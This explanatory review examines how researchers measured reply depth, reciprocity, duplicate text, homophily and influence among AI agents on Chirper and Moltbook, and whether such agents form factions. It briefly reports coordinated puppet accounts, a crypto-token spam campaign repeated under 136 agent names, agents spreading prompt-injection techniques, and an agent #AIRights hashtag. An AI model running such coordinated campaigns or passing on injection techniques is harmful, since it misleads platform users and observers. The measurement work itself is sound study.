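# Reply depth, reciprocity and duplication on agent-only social networks

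## The two networks, the measures, and what a faction requires

An agent-only social network is a website where AI agents post and people watch. An agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions, in this case posting, commenting, voting and following. An agent's operator is the person who sets it up and writes its first instructions. Researchers have closely studied two such sites, Chirper from 2023 and Moltbook from 2026. They have measured how often agents get replies, how long conversations run, how often two agents reply to each other, and how much of the text is duplicated. These measures bear on whether agents on these sites have the kind of contact from which factions could form.

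### Chirper and Moltbook

According to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (Li, Yang and Zhao, 2023), AI enthusiasts built Chirper in April 2023 as a Twitter-like site where people's only role is to describe the account they want. The description is a few lines on the agent's identity, interests and personality. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) explains that the site adds a standing instruction to act independently, pursue goals and build relationships, after which the operator can only watch. At each step, the language model chooses from a set of actions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) lists these as posting, replying, liking, disliking, following, unfollowing, searching the web, looking up trending posts and finding posts that tag the agent. The site grew to about 75,000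 agents between April 2023 and April 2024, and Fadaei and colleagues obtained records of more than 140 million of their posts, comments and reposts.

Moltbook is a Reddit-like site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026. It has topic communities called submolts and a notice that humans are "welcome to observe" (DW, *Moltbook explained*, 2026). The agents run outside the site, most of them on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own machines. They reach Moltbook through its API, which lets other programs send it requests. According to Willison's *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), an operator starts by sending the agent a link to a file of instructions. The agent registers itself and sends back a claim link, and the operator then posts a tweet to prove ownership. After that the agent can read,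 post, comment, vote and open new submolts. Meta bought the site in March 2026, and it is still running.

Operators cannot control a Chirper agent after creating it, but a Moltbook agent is somebody's assistant, and its owner can tell it what to post at any time. People could also pose as agents on Moltbook. The security researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that in the site's first weeks nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. Moltbook has since added a puzzle meant to keep people out, though a person can use a language model to solve it. Separate accounts are also not necessarily independent members. The site listed more than 1.6 million registered agents in early February 2026, while researchers at the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human owners in its database. Nagli had instructed a single agent to register a million accounts.

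Moltbook agents visit the site on a schedule. A heartbeat is a timed wake-up at which an agent runs through a list of instructions, by default every 30 minutes according to OpenClaw's documentation. The joining file that Willison quotes adds an instruction to fetch another file of steps from Moltbook and follow it if at least four hours have passed since the agent's last check. In OpenClaw's later guide, *Heartbeat migration*, ordinary scheduled jobs replace heartbeats, also with a 30-minute default. An agent that works this way may not see a reply to its comment until its next visit, and whether it returns to the thread at all can depend on the checks listed in the Moltbook file.

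### The measures, worked on one thread

A thread is a post and all the comments beneath it. Suppose agent A posts, and B, C and D each comment. A then replies to B, and B replies to A.

| Comment | What it answers | Depth | Does anyone answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, by B | A's post | 1 | Yes, A |
| 2, by C | A's post | 1 | No |
| 3, by D | A's post | 1 | No |
| 4, by A | Comment 1 | 2 | Yes, B |
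| 5, by B | Comment 4 | 3 | No |

**Comment depth** is the number of steps from a comment up to the post. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) gives the post depth 0 and places every comment one level below whatever it answers. The five depths here are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the mean is 1.6, the median 1 and the maximum 3. The mean and maximum can differ widely. If 95 more agents each reply once, directly to the post, the mean falls to 1.03, but the maximum stays at 3 because A and B's exchange is just as long.

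In a **flat thread**, every comment replies directly to the post. The example thread was flat until A replied to a comment.

**Reply incidence** is the share of comments that receive at least one direct reply. Here it is two out of five, or 40 per cent. Eziz leaves posts out of the count. Including A's post, which did get answers, would raise the figure to three out of six. The measure also needs a time limit. If A took two hours to answer B, and B then answered within seconds, only one comment in five got a reply within an hour. A comment written just before the record ends has had little chance of a reply, so Eziz's one-hour figure includes only comments that got a reply within an hour or were written at least an hour before the record ends.

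A **reply network** records only who replied to whom. It has an arrow from one agent to another if the first has ever replied to the second. In the thread, B, C and D each have an arrow to A, and A has one to B, which makes four. B's second reply adds no arrow because B already has one to A. A pair that has exchanged two replies therefore looks the same as a pair that has exchanged two hundred, unless the researcher also records the number of replies behind each arrow.

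**Reciprocity** is the share of ties that run both ways, and here the unit changes the answer. Three pairs of agents have had contact: A with B, A with C, A with D. Only the first is mutual, so reciprocity by pairs is 33 per cent. Of the four arrows, two have a partner running the other way, so reciprocity by arrows is 50 per cent. The two figures describe the same thread, and one converts into the other. If *n* pairs have had contact and *m* of them are mutual, there are *n* + *m* arrows, of which 2*m* are returned:

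reciprocity by arrows = 2*m* / (*n* + *m*)

With *n* = 3 and *m* = 1, that gives 2/4. The arrow figure is the higher of the two unless none or all of the pairs are mutual.

Researchers also differ over whether a reply must be returned in the same thread. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) counts arrows over the whole network, so a reply in one thread can be returned in another. Eziz counts pairs within a single thread. If we add a second thread in which C posts and A comments, the two threads together have five arrows, four of them returned, which is 80 per cent. Counted by pairs within each thread, the figures are 33 per cent and zero, an average of 17 per cent. Both counts are correct, and most of the gap comes from the definitions. Such gaps help explain why published figures for Moltbook range from about 20 per cent down to 1. On Chirper, researchers often calculated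 reciprocity from follows because they had the follow records, but two agents can follow each other without either having written to the other.

Under these definitions, a flat thread has no reciprocity within it, because every arrow points to the author of the post. Two agents can still form a mutual tie across flat threads if each comments on the other's posts, but the tie appears only in a count over the whole network.

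An **exact duplicate** is a message whose full text is identical to that of another message. Holtz finds duplicates by hashing, which turns each message into a short code so that identical texts can be matched quickly. If C and D had both written "Great point, following," two of the six messages in the thread, counting the post, would be duplicates, or one of the six if the first copy were not counted. If D's version differed by a single word, there would be no duplicates, so the measure misses paraphrases.

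Copied text can distort every other figure. If a researcher decides that C and D are spam and deletes them, three comments remain, two of them answered, and the one remaining pair of agents is mutual. Reply incidence rises from 40 to 67 per cent and reciprocity, by either unit, rises to 100 per cent, although the conversation between A and B has not changed.

### What makes a faction

The most developed definitions come from the study of political parties. Köllner and Basedau (2005), in *Factionalism in Political Parties*, review several and favour Dennis Beller and Frank Belloni's broad 1978 definition of a faction as a relatively organised group that competes with rivals for power inside a larger group. They also require that a faction last for some time, have a minimum of organisation, think of itself as a group, pursue political goals and stand out as a bloc. Anthropologists put more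 weight on conflict. AnthroBase's dictionary entry *Faction* defines a faction as one of two political groups in permanent conflict, and what they fight about may change. Network researchers look only at the ties. Hanneman and Riddle, in *Introduction to social network methods*, list factions among the ways of finding regions that are "locally dense, but separated to some degree" from everything around them.

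The definitions of a faction all describe a group within a larger population whose members keep dealing with one another, take the same side and are set apart from others. Some of what Köllner and Basedau require, such as a sense of belonging, is hard to infer from a log of who replied to whom, but four conditions can be tested on such data.

One requirement is repeated contact among the same members. This separates a faction from what the political scientist Richard Rose called a tendency, in which the attitudes stay stable while the people who hold them change. The distinction matters for agents because a thousand accounts running on similar models may well write similar things without any of them having met. Reply incidence limits how much contact there can be, since a comment that nobody answers starts no exchange. Depth adds a little more information, but a chain five comments deep may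 have five different authors. A better guide is what Eziz calls re-entry, the share of comments whose author has already commented in that thread. In the worked example it is one in five, because only B comments twice. But re-entry covers only one thread, and evidence of a faction should show the same agents meeting again in later threads. That takes a count of replies per pair over the whole record.

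Ties should also run both ways, which reciprocity measures. Hanneman and Riddle apply this test strictly in their worked example, counting two organisations as close only if information flows in both directions. Some real factions have less balanced ties. Köllner and Basedau describe a personalised type that depends on one leader, in which exchanges are usually lopsided and links among followers are sometimes discouraged. In a reply network, that type could look like a star, with many replies going to the leader and few coming back. Low reciprocity is therefore stronger evidence against a faction of equals than against one built around a leader.

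The third condition is that members have more contact, or friendlier contact, with each other than with outsiders. None of the measures in the worked thread tests this. A researcher first has to sort the agents into groups, then compare the share of possible ties that exist within groups with the share that exist between them. The tone of the replies matters too, because two camps in open conflict might send more replies to each other than to their own side. Fifty accounts that post exact duplicates of a slogan may be copies of one script with one owner rather than a bloc, and Moltbook had far more accounts than owners.

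The last requirement is that the group persists. Scholars of parties disagree about how much this should count. Rose and David Hine include durability in the definition of a faction, while Beller and Belloni also count loose cliques that dissolve after a single campaign. Köllner and Basedau agree with Rose and Hine but set no minimum duration. Whatever the threshold, a single snapshot cannot show whether a group lasts, however deep its threads or mutual its ties. To test durability, a study needs dated records so that it can find the groups in one period and check how many of their members are still together in the next.

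Low values on these measures make factions less likely but do not rule them out. The figures are averages over very large populations, and a small group barely changes them. If 50 agents had all answered one another on a site where the other contacts were 60,000 one-way pairs, they would form 1,225 mutual pairs, but reciprocity by pairs for the whole site would be only 2 per cent. A study of public replies also covers only part of the contact between agents. Moltbook has private messages and followers, and Holtz notes that its API gives the number of an agent's followers but not their identities.

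High values would not prove that factions exist either. If every agent replied to every other, reciprocity would be perfect, but no boundary would separate one group from another. Hanneman and Riddle make the same point about very dense networks, which almost by definition have few distinct sub-groups.

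## Chirper, 2023 to 2025: agents that choose an action and keep a short summary

Chirper's agents act in short turns, and the site chooses most of the posts an agent sees in each one. The fullest description comes from He, Wallis and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, who studied the first 28 days after the launch in April 2023 and got some of the details from the company. A turn went like this:

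1. The site retrieves the most relevant parts of the agent's backstory and of its past posts and actions, and puts them in the language model's prompt.
2. The model, acting as the character, writes a post, searches the web or asks for a list of posts, such as those that tag it or come from accounts it follows.
3. If the action returns a list of posts, the model picks a reaction to each: none, like, dislike, follow the author, unfollow the author, or reply.
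4. The site then shows the agent a feed of 20 posts. It draws them at random from a pool of up to ten posts each from the agent's searches, posts that mention it, accounts it follows, popular posts and random posts.
5. The model selects one to three of the 20. For each, it likes or dislikes the post, follows or unfollows the author, or mentions the author in a new post.

The cycle repeats the next time the site activates the agent. When all five sources are full, about four of the 20 posts mention the agent and about four come from accounts it follows. Since the agent reacts to at most three of the 20, it can easily pass over a message addressed to it, unless it has chosen to list the posts that tag it.

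According to Fadaei and colleagues, whose data run to April 2024, the site stores an agent's memory of another agent only as a short text summary, which shows whether their past encounters went broadly well or badly. The agent also sees a brief description of the other account, which starts from the operator's text and changes with later interactions. With this information, an agent could take sides in a simple way, treating one account as a friend and another as an enemy. But the summary may not include what the two disagreed about or who else was involved. Fadaei and colleagues did not test whether the summaries change whom an agent contacts.

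Operators may also have had more control than most descriptions of the site suggest. In *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) mention a feature that lets people direct their agents to comment on particular posts, and they suspect it slightly raised the number of comments on abusive posts. According to He and colleagues, operators could only watch during the first month, so the company may have added the feature later. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) note in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* that the company has not published how it selects the content agents see.

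### The datasets

In July 2023 Li and colleagues put the site at more than 45,000 accounts, most of them active and all running on ChatGPT. That was the size of the whole site, not of a sample. Five later studies used these records:

| Study | Period | Agents | Records | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | First 28 days, from April 2023 | 33,299 | 312,969 follows, likes, dislikes and mentions | GPT-3.5 |
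| Zhu and colleagues | Crawl published April 2025 | 65,856 | 1,486,356 posts and 6,296,779 comments | Open-source models |
| Coppolillo and colleagues | From 2023, end date not given | About 75,000 | 10.42 million posts and comments | Nous-Capybara (48% of content), GPT-3.5 Turbo (34.7%) |
| Hashemi and Macy | April 2023 to May 2024 | 32,000 | 7 million English posts | Not named |
| Fadaei and colleagues | 1 May 2023 to 28 April 2024 | 74,889 | Over 140 million posts, comments and reposts; 1.6 million follows | Claude 3.7, by their account |

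Two entries in the last row are doubtful. Coppolillo and colleagues have about as many agents as Fadaei and colleagues but less than a tenth of the text. Reposts, which only Fadaei and colleagues count, would explain the gap only if there were about 130 million of them. The model, Claude 3.7, is a clearer problem, because Anthropic released it in February 2025, ten months after the period ended. Coppolillo and colleagues list no Claude model. Fadaei and colleagues report that the site moved from OpenAI's models to open-source ones around July 2023, which fits the other studies.

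The main results do not depend on the 140 million figure. They come from 20,080 agents that wrote mainly in English and had posted at least 100 times, with 1,558,015 original posts and 824,505 follows among them. This filter removes accounts that posted little but does not remove copied text, so an account that posted the same English sentence 100 times would pass.

### Replies, follow-backs and repeated text

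None of these five studies reports reply incidence, comment depth or the reciprocity of replies. The closest figure is an average of 4.2 comments per post, calculated from Zhu and colleagues' totals. That average could come from most posts getting a few comments or from a few posts getting hundreds, and it doesn't show whether anyone answered the comments.

Follow-backs are much better documented. Hashemi and Macy found that 42.8 per cent of follows were returned, about the same as in human networks. They counted 223,713 mutual pairs, which implies roughly 1.05 million follows in total, so 27 per cent of pairs with at least one follow were mutual. Chance cannot explain this, because the average agent followed about 33 of the 32,000 others, and random following would have led to only about one follow in a thousand being returned.

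The follow-backs are harder to interpret. Hashemi and Macy found an unexpected bulge of agents with about 10 to 25 ties, even when they counted only mutual follows. Earlier researchers had attributed similar bulges on human networks to automated accounts. Hashemi and Macy found no cause in the site's rules or in removed accounts, and attributed the bulge to the way language models follow other accounts. Fadaei and colleagues found that reciprocity rose substantially over the year and took this as a sign of stable two-way relations forming. But their network is cumulative. Agents can unfollow, yet the data contain no unfollow events, so a pair that connected in May 2023 still counts as mutual in April 2024 even if the two never had contact again.

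He and colleagues weighted each tie by how often the two agents had engaged with each other. Their count combines follows, likes, dislikes and mentions, so it does not show how many pairs kept talking. Mentions are also unreliable because agents often invent account names. Zhu and colleagues found 232,858 mentions of accounts outside their dataset, and 99.83 per cent of those accounts did not exist. Their summary applies that percentage to all mentions, but they checked only those pointing outside the dataset.

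None of the five studies gives a rate of exact duplicates, but Zhu and colleagues found what they call parroting, in which agents repeat abusive content from the post they are answering. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical meaning, abusive comments scored 0.878 against abusive posts and 0.846 against other posts, which is not a large difference. Agents also repeated themselves. Fadaei and colleagues print one agent's posts from a single week, and most are reworded announcements that it is preparing for the same meeting about extreme sports.

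### Do similar agents form ties?

Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to form ties. He et al. looked for it with an algorithm that finds communities, or clusters of agents that have more contact with each other than with other agents. They then randomly rewired the network 1,000 times, keeping each agent's number of ties, to see how often chance alone would produce communities this distinct. Over the 28 days, communities formed around shared languages and, among the 17,746 agents who posted mostly in English, around similar content.

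The language result is the less surprising one, since an agent that searches in Japanese will mostly find posts in Japanese. The method also counts both likes and dislikes as contact, so two agents could be in the same community because they kept disliking each other's posts.

Hashemi and Macy avoided that problem by using follows instead. They turned each post into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, averaged these for each agent and compared the averages. Agents were 1.22 times as similar to others in their own community as to 100 random agents outside it. Agents may have grown alike after connecting, so Hashemi and Macy also measured similarity at the time of following. The accounts an agent followed were on average 1.91 times as similar to it as the accounts it did not follow. They describe this as agents being 1.91 times more likely to follow similar accounts, but the figure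 is a ratio of similarities, not probabilities.

Fadaei and colleagues studied how masculine or feminine each agent's language was. GPT-4o mini scored each agent's posts for each week from 0 (most masculine) to 100 (most feminine). In a test on 1,000 human Twitter users, it matched the recorded gender 84 per cent of the time. In every week of the year, agents tended to follow accounts with scores like their own, while in randomised networks with the same numbers of follows the correlation stayed close to zero.

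They then tested whether agents were more likely to follow similar accounts. For each pair of agents not yet connected, their model estimates the odds that one will follow the other by the next week, allowing for the general rate of following and the tendency to follow back. In weeks 1 to 8, widening the gap between two agents' scores by one standard deviation cut those odds by 17.5 per cent. The effect was not significant in weeks 9 to 16, and in weeks 17 to 32 agents were slightly more likely to follow accounts unlike themselves. The preference for similar accounts returned towards the end of the year. Fadaei and colleagues suggest that similarity matters most while a network is sparse. But weeks 9 to 16 ran from late June to late August 2023, when the site was changing its models, so the early preference may have come from OpenAI's models rather than from the network's stage of growth.

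Hashemi and Macy came closest to testing whether agents formed political camps. They selected 1,988 agents with at least five political posts and a clear leaning, 1,678 of them liberal and 310 conservative. Follows between the two sides were about a third (0.34) as common as chance would predict, against 0.53 in a human network. By this measure the agents were more separated than the humans, but by assortativity they were less so. Assortativity, which is 0 when ties ignore group and 1 when they never cross between groups, was only 0.13 among agents, against 0.58 among humans. The two measures may differ because assortativity takes account of how many ties each side has. If conservative agents had few ties of any kind, follows between the sides would be rare even if neither side avoided the other. Separation by toxic language was also weak, at 0.064 between agents who had ever posted something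 toxic and those who had not, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks.

### Do agents change to match their contacts?

Contact may also make agents more alike, which is called social influence. Hashemi and Macy sorted connected pairs by how long they had been connected and found that their similarity grew about sixfold over a year. The same happened among 4,805 agents with no backstory, so their operators' instructions cannot be the cause. Over the same period, agents' posts drifted away from their backstories.

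Hashemi and Macy do not compare these pairs with unconnected ones, so the sixfold figure could reflect every agent on the site coming to write in the same way. There is some evidence of this, as an AI-text detector run on 100 posts a day recognised Chirper's posts more easily over time. Hashemi and Macy think contact between agents caused that as well, though a change of model could have done so instead. They call their study descriptive, not causal.

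They also tried to predict an agent's political leaning. Using only its backstory, they reached an F1 score of 64.2 (F1 measures accuracy, with a maximum of 100). Adding its neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score to 69.2. This gain is small, and it would appear even if neighbours had no influence, provided agents had followed accounts they already agreed with.

Fadaei and colleagues have a better test, which compares each agent's weekly change in gender score with the average score of the accounts it had followed the week before. Their model removes each agent's usual level and any change common to all agents that week, so a site-wide drift cannot produce the result. Two agents might still be influencing each other at the same time, so Fadaei and colleagues estimated the followed accounts' scores from accounts that those accounts followed but the agent did not.

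This method found no clear influence in the first 32 weeks. When followed accounts scored one standard deviation higher, the agent's weekly change was 0.07 standard deviations higher in weeks 33 to 40 and 0.25 higher in weeks 41 to 48. Those 16 weeks ran from December 2023 to March 2024. The estimate for the study's last four weeks was too uncertain to use. The simpler model, without the extra step, gave only 0.02 and 0.05 for the same two windows. The larger figures are valid only if the more distant accounts affect the agent solely through the accounts it follows. That is questionable on Chirper because the feed described by He and colleagues also contained popular and random posts, so an agent could have read the distant accounts directly.

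Coppolillo and colleagues studied toxic language, and looked at comments instead of follows. They counted a text as toxic if its toxicity score was in the top tenth. The more posts an agent had commented on, the more likely it was to have written a toxic comment, and the rise was steeper when the posts were toxic. The number of toxic posts an agent had commented on predicted whether it ever wrote a toxic comment with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing yes. This is partly because an agent that comments more has more chances to write something toxic. The agents also chose which posts to comment on, so a tendency to pick hostile threads could account for the rest.

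### Similar agents without a group

These results make it very unlikely that Chirper's ties are random. They do not show that agents prefer similar agents, because search and recommendation could produce the same pattern. Suppose an operator creates an agent that loves cats, one of the most common subjects in Chirper backstories. The agent searches for "cats", finds posts by other cat-loving agents and follows a few of the agents that wrote them. Their posts then appear in its feed, where it likes some of them. A researcher would find a dense cluster of similar agents, even though none of them had rejected agents with other interests or recognised the others as a group.

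The tests for homophily cannot rule this out, because all of them use the whole population as the baseline. He and colleagues rewired ties across the entire network, Hashemi and Macy compared followed accounts with all the others, and Fadaei and colleagues treated every active agent as someone who could have been followed. But an agent could choose only among the few accounts the site showed it. A fairer test would compare how often agents picked similar authors with how often those authors appeared in their feeds and search results. That requires a record of what each agent saw, which Coppolillo and colleagues did not have. They used follows as a substitute and found no meaningful correlation between whom agents followed and which posts they liked or commented on. If that is right, a cluster in the follow network may not be a group of agents who talk to each other.

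It is also unclear whether any cluster kept its members, because neither Hashemi and Macy nor Fadaei and colleagues tracked community membership from month to month. Some causes lasted. The hashtag #AIRights, which Hashemi and Macy traced to 1,833 agents, first appeared in April 2023 and peaked in July 2023 and again in March 2024. Hashemi and Macy do not report how many agents took part in both peaks. If few did, #AIRights was a tendency rather than a faction, in Rose's terms.

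## Moltbook's first days, January 2026: answered posts, unanswered comments and copied text

Within days of Moltbook's launch, David Holtz of Columbia University measured reply incidence, comment depth and the rate of exact duplicates, none of which the main Chirper studies had measured. The data cover about three and a half days, from 27 to 31 January 2026, and contain 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments by 6,159 active agents.

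Holtz collected the comments through Moltbook's API, which returned at most 1,000 per post. At most 115 posts can have reached that limit, because 115 threads of 1,000 comments would make up the whole dataset. In those threads, some comments may look unanswered only because their replies were not among the 1,000 returned. Holtz also included copied messages when measuring replies and depth, so those figures include spam.

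### Posts got comments, but comments rarely got replies

Of all posts, 94.6 per cent had at least one comment, but 93.5 per cent of comments had no reply. Some press coverage did not distinguish posts from comments. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box*, wrote that 93.5 per cent of agents' "remarks" went unanswered, and took this as a sign that they weren't listening to one another. If "remarks" includes posts, the figure is 84 per cent, because about 13,100 posts had comments.

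So agents could expect comments on their posts but not replies to their comments. Threads had enough comments for most to be answered. The average thread had about eight, and if each after the first had replied to the one before it, seven of the eight would have had a reply.

In the figure for posts, a post counts as answered if it has a single comment, even a stock one or one from the post's own author. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that 8 per cent of replies between 28 January and 5 February were agents responding to themselves.

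They also found that 55.1 per cent of the 137,485 posts in their data had no comments, ten times the share Holtz found. Missing data probably explains part of the gap. Their archive has 345,580 comments, or 2.5 per post, while Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, collected 3,882,705 comments on 370,737 posts up to 8 February, more than ten per post. The three extra days can't account for the difference, because a fourteen-day dataset in Li (2026), *The Moltbook Illusion*, has only 447,043 comments. The 55.1 per cent figure is therefore probably too high, though the true share may still have risen after January.

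Threads in Holtz's data were shallow, with a mean comment depth of 1.07 and a maximum of 5. Since 6.5 per cent of comments got a reply, at least that share of comments must have been replies to other comments, which are at depth 2 or more. These account for at least 0.065 of the 0.07 by which the mean exceeds the minimum depth of 1. Allowing for rounding, at most about 1 per cent of comments were at depth 3 or more. Depth 3 is where a commenter can first answer a reply to its own comment, so commenters almost never did this. Zhang and colleagues put 0.09 per cent of comments at that level over their nine days. Their maximum depth is 4, but they count a direct reply to the post as 0, so it is the same as Holtz's 5. They note that Reddit threads often go deeper than 10.

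Holtz also sorted the threads by shape. Both a "wide tree" and a "deep chain" have at least five comments. A wide tree goes no deeper than depth 2 and has at least half of its comments directly under the post. A deep chain reaches depth 4 or more, with under 30 per cent of its comments directly under the post. Most threads were wide trees or had fewer than five comments, and deep chains were rare.

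The first comment came after a median of 24 seconds. A comment that quick is weak evidence of a script, because scheduled agents could have been just as fast. Scripts could have commented on every new post, since Li reports that the site had no rate limits at launch. But Li also reports that agents typically woke every four hours or more, and if 6,159 agents each visited every four hours, at scattered times, one would arrive about every 2.3 seconds. Only one in 15 would have to comment on a given new post for the median wait to be about 24 seconds. This calculation is rough because fewer agents were active at the start.

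Agents received a median of six replies from others and gave a median of one, counting comments on posts as replies. Total replies given and received must be equal, so a minority of busy accounts must have written most of the comments. The Gini coefficient of activity, which is 0 when all agents write equally often and approaches 1 when a single agent writes everything, was 0.84. This matters for factions because in a group of three where every pair has a mutual tie, each member has to reply to two others. At least half of the agents replied to no more than one, so they can't have belonged to such a group during these days.

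### How Holtz counted copies

Holtz grouped the 128,906 messages by their hashes, which is far quicker than making the roughly 8.3 billion comparisons needed to check every pair. This method misses copies that differ by even an extra space or a different name at the top, unless the researcher strips such details first, so the count of copies is a minimum.

The rate also depends on whether the first copy of each text counts as a duplicate. Suppose *N* messages contain *U* different texts, of which *S* appear only once. Then:

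share of messages with at least one twin = (*N* − *S*) / *N*

share of messages that repeat an earlier one = (*N* − *U*) / *N*

A duplication rate can count every message whose text appears more than once, or it can leave out the first appearance of each text. The choice matters little when a few texts account for most of the copying. If one text appears 100 times among 200 messages and the rest are all different, the rate is 50 per cent with the first appearance counted and 49.5 per cent without it. If 50 texts appear twice each and the other 100 messages are all different, the rates are 50 and 25 per cent.

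A few texts accounted for much of the duplication on Moltbook. Holtz found that 34.1 per cent of all messages, about 44,000, were exact duplicates. Seven templates, mostly promotion and stock replies, made up 16.1 per cent of all messages, or nearly half of the duplicates, with an average of almost 3,000 copies each.

Krishnan (2026) got a similar result in *Moltbook vs. Reddit* from a snapshot of 35,589 messages. In samples matched for length, 36.3 per cent of Moltbook messages had an exact duplicate, against 0.29 per cent of Reddit messages from April 2019. Matching for length matters because very short messages, such as "thanks", often repeat by coincidence. Even so, the gap may partly reflect different levels of spam control, since Reddit had years of practice at stopping mass posting and Moltbook had only just opened.

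Copied text does not explain the lack of replies in Holtz's data. Even if all 44,000 duplicates were comments that nobody answered, removing them would raise the share of comments with a reply from 6.5 to only about 10.5 per cent.

### Posts and comments counted apart

Holtz's 34.1 per cent combines posts and comments, and 89 per cent of the messages were comments. The rate for comments alone must lie between 26 per cent, if every post was a duplicate, and 38 per cent, if no post was. Zhang and colleagues counted the two separately and found that 79.4 per cent of posts were original but only 48.8 per cent of comments. None of the counts in this table leaves out spam:

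| Study | Dates in 2026 | Messages counted | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27 to 31 January | 128,906 posts and comments | 34.1% |
| Krishnan | Snapshot, paper dated 31 January | 35,589 messages | 36.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | 137,485 posts | 20.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | 345,580 comments | 51.2% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | 370,737 posts | 32.9% |

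The 51.2 per cent for comments is well above the maximum possible in Holtz's data, so either copying increased after January or the two datasets captured different comments. The first explanation has some support. In an earlier version of his paper, Li found that four accounts had written 32.4 per cent of all comments, and that 99.8 per cent of those with a usable date were posted on 5 February, five days after Holtz's data end.

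The two duplication rates for posts also differ. Zerhoudi and colleagues found the higher rate, even though they counted a post as a duplicate only if both its title and its body matched another's, which should lower the rate. Their data run three days longer and cover about half of the posts on the site at the time, so the difference may come from the dates or from which posts they captured.

Some of the copying came from a few sources. The most common comment in Zhang and colleagues' data, a stock reflection linked to an account called botcrong, appeared 10,637 times and made up about 6 per cent of all duplicate comments. The largest campaign among posts repeated a line of code 2,411 times under 136 agent names. The code requests units of a cryptocurrency token called CLAW. Another set of 141 accounts had numbered names beginning "coalition\_node\_". Zhang and colleagues think the accounts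 in such a set are probably puppets with a single owner.

Of the agents studied, 3,734 (13.7 per cent) showed at least one sign of coordination. The signs were duplicate text, numbered names, self-replies and activity at the same times as other agents. Shared timing is weak evidence, because unrelated agents with the same wake-up schedule would also be active together.

### Did the agents all write alike?

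A third of messages were duplicated, and Holtz also interprets the word frequencies on Moltbook as a sign of formulaic writing. Most large bodies of text follow Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the word ranked *r* is proportional to 1/*r*^*s*. In English the exponent *s* is about 1, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the first. Holtz found an exponent of 1.70 on Moltbook, which makes the tenth word only about a fiftieth as common as the first.

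Krishnan also found a narrower vocabulary on Moltbook. Distinct words made up 5.6 per cent of all the words in the Moltbook sample, against 10.3 per cent on Reddit. The entropy of the word counts, which measures how unpredictable the next word is when context is ignored, was 11.44 bits on Moltbook and 12.25 on Reddit, equivalent to picking at random from about 2,800 and 4,900 equally common words. But copying can produce all of these results. A template that appears 3,000 times adds at least 3,000 uses of each of its words, even if every other message on the site is original.

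To separate copying from a shared style, Holtz compared the messages that were left once the duplicates were out. The measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of different words two messages share divided by the number of different words in both together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The word-overlap score for two messages is 1 when they use exactly the same words and 0 when they share none. The mean was 0.041. Two messages of 50 different words each would have that score if they shared about four words, which could easily be words like "the" and "and". The low mean suggests that some accounts were copying text word for word while the others wrote different things.

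It does not rule out a common style, since two messages can make the same point in the same tone with few words in common. Holtz also had no human sample to compare with. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (November 2026) does, and reports an average similarity between comments of 0.321 on Moltbook, 0.225 on Reddit, and 0.458 in a simulation where a single model played many personas. These scores are not on the same scale as Holtz's, and the Moltbook and Reddit threads were not matched by topic. Still, they suggest that Moltbook's agents wrote more alike than people do, but less alike than the personas played by a single model.

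According to *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), much of the apparent sameness between Moltbook's communities comes from the same agents writing in many of them. Individual agents were easier to identify from their writing than Reddit users were. Some differences from Reddit remained when every author counted equally. For example, the gap in the use of function words, such as "the" and "of", narrowed from 0.99 to about 0.74 standard deviations in comments, which is still large.

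Li, by contrast, concluded that agents did not develop a consistent topic or style, because posts by the same agent had very little in common. Both findings may be right if agents kept changing the subject but not their habits of phrasing. A recognisable style would make it easier for agents in a faction to tell members from outsiders, but neither study tested whether agents used style this way.

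### An imitation of social life, or another kind

Holtz offers two readings of the results and does not choose between them. The agents may be producing a "Potemkin version of human sociality", in which the posts and comments look like a forum but involve little real exchange. Or they may have their own way of interacting, which need not involve replies.

The overall shape of the network doesn't help to decide between the two readings. A few agents were very active and most were not, and the average distance between two agents was 2.91 steps. Human networks look similar, but Holtz points out that many other kinds of network do too. The less human features, such as shallow threads and a reciprocity of 0.197, also fit both readings.

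The content of the agents' messages is more informative, but also easy to over-interpret. Holtz found that 68.1 per cent of unique messages contained a word related to identity or the self. The word list includes "think", "feel" and "experience", so a message as ordinary as "I think this works" would count. The phrase "my human" appeared in 9.4 per cent of messages. Li traced it to the instruction file that Moltbook gave the agents, which suggested sharing something they had helped their human with that day. The agents may therefore have used the phrase because they followed the same file, rather than because they developed a custom by copying each other.

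Zhang and colleagues favour the first reading and call Moltbook's social life an illusion. They argue, among other things, that the agents who discuss consciousness most interact least, but their own figures do not support this. They divided agents into four equal groups by how often the agents used such language. The group that used it most had 22.1 partners, fewer than the 35.4 of the next group down but more than the 18.0 of the group that used it least.

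Some support for the second reading comes from Zerhoudi and colleagues, who tracked when communities first mentioned tools and techniques such as GitHub, trading and prompt injection. For most of these, the first mentions were closer together than when the researchers shuffled the dates at random. Agents may therefore have picked up ideas from posts they never answered. However, a news story that reached many operators on the same day could produce the same pattern, and for the riskiest techniques the timing was no different from chance.

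Both readings also assume that the agents were acting on their own, which Holtz could not verify. Li tried to estimate how many were by measuring how regularly they posted. For each agent with at least five posts, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. He found that 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which he treats as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which he treats as a sign of human prompting.

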